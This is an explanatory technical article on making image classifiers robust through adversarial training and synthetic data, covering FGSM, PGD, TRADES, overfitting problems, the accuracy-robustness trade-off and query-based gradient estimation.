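# Adversarial training and synthetic data for making image classifiers robust

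## How image classifiers fail and what retraining on hard images means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "fire truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks. To train one, a computer adjusts the network until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of example photographs. A network that does well on ordinary test photographs can still fail on other images, including some that people find easy. One way to reduce these failures is to retrain the network on images that cause them. These may be existing photographs with small changes that cause errors (adversarial examples), or whole scenes made by a 3D renderer or an image-generating model (synthetic data).

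### Weights, loss and gradient

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier, f, turns this list into one score per class through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and outputs the class with the highest score. The adjustable multipliers are the weights, written θ, and a network commonly has millions of them. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. It is near zero when the correct class gets a high score and large when a wrong class does.

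The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training takes a batch of images, computes this gradient, moves every weight a little way downhill, and repeats. The aim is to minimise the expected loss over the distribution D that the training images came from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]$$

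The same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. This gradient shows which small changes to the image would raise the loss fastest, so gradients are as useful for attacking a classifier as for training one.

Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning continues training a finished network on new images, often changing only some of the layers. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) took networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and retrained only the last layer, for 20 passes through 12,843 images of its own. This takes little compute, but a new last layer cannot distinguish a turned bus from a train if the earlier layers discard the information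 needed to tell them apart.

### Four kinds of failure

An attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, by moving pixel values about one step on the 256-step scale used in ordinary image files. In their explanation, one unit of the network multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so these small shifts can add up to a large change.

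Image classifiers can fail without an attacker when images are corrupted by low-light noise, motion blur, fog or heavy compression. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet test photographs. On clean images, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, against 43.5% for the older AlexNet, so it made 55% as many mistakes. Averaged over the corruptions, it made 76.7% as many, so much of the improvement on clean photographs did not carry over to corrupted ones.

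Classifiers also fail on poses, lighting and backgrounds that are scarce in their training photographs. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, on rendered 3D models of 30 objects from road scenes. The network recognised a school bus from the front, but not when it was flipped over or too close to the camera. For the median object, it was right in only 3.09% of random poses. That figure overstates how often a road camera would fail, because random poses include many vehicles that are upside down or tiny in the frame. The network labelled 83.23% of the renders correctly in ordinary views, so the renders themselves were adequate. More worryingly, changing a typical object's pitch by about 8° from a pose the network had got right could be enough to cause an error. Switching between bright, medium and dark light changed accuracy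 by a median of only 2.29 points, but accuracy was already near 3% and could not fall much further.

Backgrounds can have a similar effect. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed a recognition system that handled cows on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that several later vision networks and vision-language models were still brittle when objects appeared in unusual poses, with Gemini 1.5 a clear exception. People did well on these images, but only when they had enough time to look.

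A network may also rely on a spurious cue, a feature that often accompanies a class in the training data but doesn't define it, and then fail on the rare images where the cue and the class don't match. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had fitted every training image, including the rare ones, so the errors came from poor generalisation within the small group. The cow on the beach is arguably another example, if the network had used grass as a cue for cows. Waterbirds is easier to diagnose because the researchers knew the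 cue and could count the images in each combination.

### The worst image in a set

Retraining on hard images has a general form that covers all of these cases, at least approximately. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it for pixel changes. Around each image x, the trainer defines a set S(x) of allowed variants, all of which should keep the label y, and then minimises the loss on the worst of them:

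$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches, with the weights fixed, for the variant with the highest loss. The outer minimisation trains the network on what the attack finds. Adversarial training alternates between them on each batch, so the hard images are always made against the current weights. Jain and colleagues used an approximation that needs less computation. They made hard images once, against the original network, replaced half of the training set with them, and retrained for another 20 passes. But because this collection is fixed, it may lack failures that a new search against the retrained network would find.

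For pixel changes, S is usually a ball, the set of all images x + δ for which the size of δ is at most ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, and it has meaning only together with a norm, the rule for measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, shifting every value by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.66. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget therefore allows faint changes everywhere, while an ℓ2 budget also allows a strong change in one spot.

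Neither norm suits a bus that has turned. Even a slight rotation moves edges across many pixels, which makes it a large change in pixel terms, although a person sees the same object. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, instead defined S by three numbers: a rotation of at most 30° and a horizontal and a vertical shift of at most about 10% of the image size. With a renderer, S can be a range of scene parameters. Write φ for those parameters (object pose, camera position, lighting, background) and R(φ) for the image that the renderer makes from them. The scheme becomes

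$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(\varphi,y)}\Big[\max_{\varphi'\in S(\varphi)} L(\theta,R(\varphi'),y)\Big]$$

Distance is harder to define here, because a radian of rotation and a shift in an object's surface points have no common unit. In one of their searches, Jain and colleagues therefore set separate limits, 1.0 for pose and 0.05 for the surface points. S can also be large. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the attack of Alcorn and colleagues as one in which the adversary may choose any pose.

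If the loss is low on every image in S, no allowed change will fool the classifier. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside S. For example, Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel changes did not make a network robust to rotation. The guarantee is also hard to verify, because the inner maximum generally cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. A search can find an image with high loss and still miss one with higher loss.

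### Random images and the average loss

A trainer can skip the search and draw variants from S at random, as ordinary data augmentation does. This changes the objective, because the inner maximum becomes an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S(x)}\,[L(\theta,x',y)]$$

Suppose a classifier labels a bus correctly in 98 of 100 equally likely poses. Its average accuracy is 98%, but an adversary who can choose the pose can make it fail every time. Training on random poses will seldom include the two bad ones, and it can leave them misclassified if correcting them would make the classifier slightly worse elsewhere.

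Training on random changes to pixels protects a classifier much less than training on adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. Those networks misclassified 86.2% to 90.4% of adversarial examples, about the same as the 89.4% for a network without any such training. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, though this somewhat overstates the method's robustness because the test used the same simple one-step attack as the training. Random noise helps so little because its changes mostly cancel out in the network's weighted sums, which the attack exploits, so it rarely produces a hard image.

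Engstrom and colleagues applied ten random rotations and shifts to each image and trained on the version with the highest loss. With one draw this is ordinary augmentation, and with more draws it approaches the worst case. Their best ImageNet model, whose methods included this training and a majority vote over transformed copies at test time, reached 56% accuracy against the strongest search, compared with 34% for a network trained with random augmentation alone.

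The worst case is not always the right target. No attacker chooses the fog that a camera encounters, and for corruptions like this Hendrycks and Dietterich measure average accuracy, ideally weighted by how often each corruption occurs. Sagawa and colleagues add that a very broad set of possible shifts can force training to account for implausible ones. For spurious cues, they minimise the average loss of the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, rather than the loss of the worst single image. With training stopped early so that the network could not fit every image, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%, with an average accuracy of 93.2%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for the same method. However, the groups have to match the shift that actually occurs. When the mix of species inside the rare group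 changed, most of the earlier methods tested in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lost worst-group accuracy.

### Access to find hard images, access to retrain

How somebody can search S depends on what the classifier's owner lets them see.

| Access to the classifier | How to look for hard images |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | Follow the gradient of the loss towards a harmful change |
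| Class scores (black-box) | Make small changes, watch the scores move, and estimate a direction from the differences |
| Predicted label only (black-box) | Try many variants and keep those that get a wrong label |
| None | Find hard images for another network and hope that they transfer |

Estimating a direction from scores takes few queries when S has few dimensions. Alcorn and colleagues described a pose with nine numbers, so testing each of them in both directions took 18 renders per step. Doing the same with 150,000 pixel values would take 300,000 queries. When a renderer produces the images, computing an exact gradient requires a differentiable renderer as well as white-box access to the classifier.

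A high transfer rate is weak evidence that poses which fool one classifier transfer to another if the second classifier already gets most poses wrong. A median of 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet, but AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects.

Retraining requires permission to update the model's weights or add a part to it, such as a new final layer, which query access does not provide. A firm that rents a classifier through a web service can collect a thousand pictures of buses that the classifier gets wrong, but it must rely on the owner to retrain the model on them. An owner with full access can still search for such pictures using only queries, and may prefer to if the best renderer has no gradients.

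### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that get the right label. Robust accuracy is the share that keep the right label under every change in S:

$$\text{clean}=\mathbb{P}\,[f(x)=y] \qquad \text{robust}=\mathbb{P}\,[f(x')=y \text{ for all } x'\in S(x)]$$

The worst variant is chosen separately for each image, as in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for adversarial robustness puts the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this would apply the same change to the whole test set, which is a much weaker attack.

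Clean and robust accuracy can be very far apart. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Engstrom and colleagues measured 93% clean accuracy for an ordinary network and 3% when a grid search picked the rotation and shift. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against weaker attacks that had no access to its weights. Because an attack can miss the worst image, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

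### A bus that turns

An image classifier built by Jain and colleagues labelled 96.9% of ordinary bus renders correctly, but none after a search had altered the buses' pose and shape. Its training set held 445 images of buses and 5,421 of cars. Adding more ordinary bus photographs might not help, because people tend to photograph buses from the same few angles.

Researchers have to choose which rotations to include. In their comparisons with random sampling, Jain and colleagues used a narrow range of 0.3 radians (about 17°) in either direction and a wide one of 0.75 radians (about 43°). The narrow range might be enough for a camera mounted slightly askew. Neither range includes a bus lying on its roof after a crash, a case where correct classification is perhaps most important for a driving system. A wider range gives the search more images to cover and the network more to fit with the same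 weights.

Retraining must also improve recognition of buses that weren't in the training images. A network that has only memorised one 3D model from every side will fail on other makes of bus, and one that now applies the label "bus" too freely will mislabel trains. The main question is whether the network now recognises a turned bus in a photograph. If all the turned buses in training were rendered, good results on more renders don't show that it does.

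## Retraining on adversarial examples found with gradients

A trainer with white-box access can use the pixel gradients of the loss to make images that are hard to classify, then train the classifier on them. This form of adversarial training goes back to 2014. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still count it among the most effective defences on standard benchmarks.

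### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so if the loss were linear in the pixels, the attacker would increase it most by moving every value the full ε in the direction of its slope.

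For a linear classifier this is exactly the worst case. Take one that multiplies the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image by 3,072 weights and adds up the results, with a positive score meaning "bus" and a negative one "train". Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step pixel scale. Changing one value moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing all of them in the harmful direction moves it by

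$$\epsilon m n = \tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

A bus that scored +0.5 now scores −0.46 and gets the label "train", although no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. The 3,072 changes add up because they all push the score the same way. If every weight has size 0.01 and the direction of each change is random instead, the score typically moves by only 0.017, 55 times less. The gap widens in larger images because the attacker's total grows with the number of inputs, while the random total grows only with the square root of that number.

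Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. That is a large change to the pixels, but people can still read the digits.

In a linear classifier, the attack lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a pixel's average values for buses and trains each lie less than ε from their midpoint, the pixel adds less to the correct score on average than the attacker can subtract by changing it. Adversarial training therefore pushes the pixel's weight towards zero, even though the pixel helps distinguish the classes.

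### Several smaller steps

A neural network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the clean image can point the wrong way by the time every pixel has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues trained against, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

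Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back into the allowed set S(x) if a step has left it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips the total change in each value to between −ε and ε and keeps the value within the valid colour range. For an ℓ2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it exceeds the budget. The search normally starts from a random point within the budget.

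On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made with seven steps of PGD. Each step changed a pixel's value by up to 2, and the total change per pixel was limited to 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

Mądry and colleagues tested how often PGD misses the highest loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks. They acknowledged that their experiments can't rule out an isolated higher peak, and they examined only a few images this closely.

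### The training loop

With PGD as the inner search, the training loop for a batch of, say, 128 images runs as follows.

1. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack: compute the gradient for the pixels, take a step, project, and repeat ten times.
3. Run the network on the altered images and compute the loss against their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss for the weights, and move the weights a little way downhill.
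5. Take the next batch and attack it with the new weights.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although slightly different weights would have produced slightly different images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions by showing that the ordinary gradient for the weights, computed at the true worst image, also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues instead supported the shortcut with experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

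The attack in step 2 requires gradients through everything between the image and the loss, including preprocessing. Preprocessing often subtracts the mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the trainer mistakenly applies the budget of 8/255 after this step, the original pixels change by only 2/255, and the network trains against an attack a quarter as strong as intended. Rounding and JPEG compression are harder to handle because their slopes are zero or undefined. A trainer has to replace them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or the attack will fail even where adversarial examples exist. This failure is one form of gradient masking.

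Training with a ten-step attack needs eleven forward-backward passes per image, ten for the attack and one for the weight update, while ordinary training needs one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran the CIFAR-10 code of Mądry and colleagues on a single graphics card and put the full training time at 4,966 minutes, or almost 83 hours. Much of that time had little to do with the attack. With a different network, a faster schedule for the learning rate (the size of the weight steps) and lower-precision arithmetic, they reached 45% robust accuracy with the same seven-step attack in about 17 minutes. A variant called "free" adversarial training, which gets the pixel and weight gradients from one backward pass and repeats each batch several times, took equally long. With one-step attacks, which need only two passes per image, they reached that accuracy in about 6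 minutes.

### The TRADES loss

The loop above minimises the loss on altered images only. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a robust classifier can go wrong in two ways. It can mislabel the clean image, or it can label the clean image correctly but change its answer somewhere within the budget. The two error rates add up to the robust error. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. Writing p(x) for the network's list of class probabilities on image x, the objective is

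$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in S(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x),p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the output can change when the image changes, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. This term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

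Raising the weight 1/λ increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at a weight of 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at a weight of 5. The first increase in weight added 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while the second added 6 and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

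TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images because the second term in its loss does not use the label y. The method is still in use, and Huang and colleagues train their CIFAR networks with it.

### Choosing the settings

The budget must be small enough for every altered image to keep its label. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so the attack used in that report must have been weak. Recent work on CIFAR-10 mostly uses a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or about 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm, and work on ImageNet usually uses 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Robustness may not extend far past the training budget. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues stayed accurate up to its training budget, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it.

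A larger budget also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small digit networks against PGD, they gave every image the same label, although the same networks did well with ordinary training. Correctly classifying every point in a ball around each image takes a more complicated boundary than classifying the image alone.

The number of steps and the step size have to be chosen together, because the steps must add up to enough distance to cross the perturbation budget and still allow changes of direction. The CIFAR recipe of Huang and colleagues uses ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

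Attacks with fewer steps may be enough for most of the training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained ImageNet networks for 200 passes through the data with one-step attacks on shrunken images, then for 20 passes with three-step attacks on full-sized ones. This gave 73.0% clean and 52.5% robust accuracy. Using three steps in the long first stage doubled the computation, left robust accuracy at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 71.8%. Skipping the short second stage reduced robust accuracy to 39.3%, though part of that difference must come from image size, which also changed. A version with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned web images, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

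Trainers can also keep some clean images in each batch. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight:

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac12 L(\theta,x',y)$$

Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with its adversarial version. TRADES keeps the loss on clean images and adds a penalty, weighted by 1/λ, for predictions that change when the image is perturbed. This weight gives more direct control over the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

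A network that starts from existing weights doesn't have to learn basic visual features while training on adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues start their ImageNet networks from general-purpose vision models that others have trained on a very large collection of images, then train all further stages adversarially. This kind of fine-tuning is the natural choice for repairing a classifier already in use, but it requires enough compute to update all the layers, not only the last.

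### Sudden collapse under one-step training

Adversarial training would take little compute with one-step attacks, but these attacks can fail abruptly. The first experiments showed a sign of trouble, as the adversarially trained digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues made more errors on FGSM examples built with an ordinary network's gradients (19.6%) than with its own (17.9%). An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a single step was probably missing the worst images.

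Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one-step attacks at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The result depended on where the attack began and how far it moved:

| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
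| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

In the failed runs, accuracy against PGD fell to zero within a short stretch of training, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting, and it doesn't show up in clean accuracy. A trainer can catch the collapse by running PGD on a small batch from time to time, then going back to the last good weights. This brought accuracy against PGD back to 38.9% for the first row of the table and 40.4% for the last.

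Their explanation was that the attack had too little variety. A single full step from the clean image changes nearly every value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. It can learn to label images at the corners of the allowed set correctly and still mislabel those between the clean image and the corners. Starting the attack from a random point adds some of these intermediate images to the training.

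*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that the size of the change matters more than its variety. According to the paper, a random start makes the final change smaller on average, and FGSM's straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation. If the start is uniformly random, clipping leaves an average change per value of 75% of ε with a step of 8/255 and 86% with a step of 10/255. With a step of 16/255, where the collapse returned, every value changes by the full ε. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that attacks with a small step of 4/255 did not cause collapse, which is hard to explain by variety. Starting from the clean image, these attacks are no more varied than the ones that failed, but they move half as far.

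*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offered a third account, in which networks collapse repeatedly but remain robust if training can restore them. It tested this by training a network using FGSM without random starts and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. That network stayed robust through several collapses, while one trained using FGSM with random starts and no PGD failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This account is compatible with the argument about distance, which concerns the cause of a collapse rather than the recovery from it.

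A random start seems mainly to delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. It also works less well at larger budgets. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measured 22.2% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.7% for training with ten steps of PGD. Small budgets are safer. Wang and colleagues used one-step attacks in both stages of one ImageNet run, with a step of 4/255, and got 50.6% robust accuracy against twenty steps of PGD.

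### Robust overfitting

Training with many attack steps avoids the sudden collapse but has a slower problem of its own. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get much worse, when training continues for a long time. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is not true of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it peaked shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, about halfway through training, and then fell on test images while the network went on getting better at the training images. The same happened on the other datasets they tried, here with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

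| Dataset | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy regularly on images kept out of training and keeping the weights that did best. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, after noticing that the error on adversarial validation images kept changing after the ordinary validation error had levelled off. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, and augmentation that masks or blends images, but none clearly beat early stopping. Training with extra unlabelled images sometimes did, but its results varied a lot from one pass over the training data to the next.

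Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training came from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with the final weights of a PGD-trained model. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from plain PGD training by stopping early, and when they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Their best figures are slightly too high because they used the test set to pick checkpoints. A separate validation set would remove that bias.

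Robust overfitting was still a recognised problem in 2026. Huang and colleagues write that the most effective remedy so far is arguably to train on large sets of images from diffusion models. This suggests that a shortage of training images causes much of the overfitting.

### The dispute over clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered photographs. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

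Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that a loss of this kind can be unavoidable, and proved that it is in an artificial example. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. With 10,000 weak features whose means are 0.03 from zero, their average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on them. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can move those means to the wrong side of zero, and the average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature resists the attack, but its accuracy is limited to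 95%.

This is the linear example again, with many tiny changes adding up, except that here the weak features are truly useful. Their theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. More data doesn't help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution itself.

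Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example, a number line cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. Every point is within ε of the other class, so an attack can make the perfect classifier fail on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argued that the image benchmarks do not resemble the strips. Images of different classes that lie close together are so rare that the test sets don't seem to contain any. If no two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap, and some function labels every ball correctly. The paper concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods and is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

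This reply is weaker against the example of Tsipras and colleagues. Two random inputs from their distribution will differ by several units in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, so any test set drawn from it also looks well separated, yet the theorem still holds. Separation shows that some function is accurate and robust on a given set of test images, but not that anyone could find that function without having seen those images.

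Another reply is that the loss of clean accuracy comes from having too little training data. An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues seems to contradict this, because adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it only as the training set grew. But robust classifiers may need far more images than ordinary ones before the loss shrinks again. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposed adding a large set of unlabelled images, which an ordinary network first labels. The robust network then trains on these and the originally labelled images. This keeps its answers on clean images close to the ordinary network's, while the second term of TRADES keeps those answers stable.

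More recent measurements favour the data explanation for much of the loss, at least on CIFAR-10. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked published robust networks whose training had included generated images, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. The largest CIFAR-10 network had 93.3% clean accuracy, about 2 points below the 95.2% of the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues. The real loss is probably somewhat larger, because an ordinary network of the same size would likely exceed 95.2%. Experiments of this kind cannot rule out that a loss of a few points is inherent.

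The larger shortfall is now in robust accuracy. The same network classified 70.7% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, so an attacker could still turn a correct answer into a wrong one on more than a fifth of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the corresponding network scored 75.2% on clean images and 42.7% under attack.

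## Retraining on adversarial examples found without gradients

Without the gradients that PGD needs, an attacker can search for adversarial examples using class scores or predicted labels alone, or make them on a substitute, a different network whose weights are available. All of these methods can supply images for retraining, but the query-based searches take a great deal of computation when they change pixels.

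### Searching with class scores

The most direct replacement for a gradient is a finite difference. To estimate the slope for one pixel value, the attacker raises it slightly and queries the classifier, lowers it by the same amount and queries again, then divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two. If e_i is an image that is 1 at value i and 0 elsewhere, and h is the size of the change, the estimate is

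$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(\theta,x+he_i,y)-L(\theta,x-he_i,y)}{2h}$$

Repeating this for every pixel value gives a full gradient, and the rest of PGD stays the same.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per value. Ten steps take 61,440 queries per image, and one pass over the 50,000 training images takes about 3.1 billion. At 100 queries a second, a web service would need almost a year to answer them. On the trainer's own hardware, the search would still take two or three thousand times as much computation as PGD, which needs ten forward and ten backward passes per image.

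With six scene parameters instead of pixels, estimating a gradient takes 12 queries. Ten steps take 120, so a pass over 50,000 scenes at ten steps each takes 6 million. Each query also needs a new render, which may take longer than the classification.

An attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the pixel values at once along random directions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, with an estimator called natural evolution strategies (NES).

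1. Draw n random images u₁ to uₙ, with every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each one, query the classifier at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is a small number.
3. Multiply each random image by the slope of the loss along it, and average the results.
4. Use this average as the gradient in a PGD step.

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(\theta,x+\sigma u_i,y)-L(\theta,x-\sigma u_i,y)\big]\,u_i$$

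With 50 directions, this takes 100 queries per gradient instead of 6,144, and a pass of ten-step training takes 50 million queries instead of 3.1 billion. The estimate is right on average, at least for small σ, but a single estimate is mostly noise. If the loss is linear in d pixel values, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient. For 50 directions and 3,072 values, the error is almost eight times as long as the gradient.

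For the linear bus classifier from the previous section, one step along the exact gradient at a budget of 8/255 lowered the bus's score of +0.5 by 0.96, enough to make the label wrong. An estimate from 50 directions gets the sign right for only about 55% of the pixel values, so the same step lowers the score by about 0.10. That is still better than a random change, which typically raises or lowers the score by 0.017. To change the label in one step, the attacker needs about 1,500 directions, or 3,000 queries, which is about half as many queries as the exact gradient requires. Taking several smaller steps averages out some of the noise, but every step needs its own queries.

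Noise in the gradient estimate also makes the adversarial examples weaker, so training on them is in effect training with a smaller perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on purely random noise gave almost no robustness. A very small σ can produce changes that are lost when a service rounds pixel values to 256 levels or scores to two decimals, while a large σ measures the slope over too wide a region.

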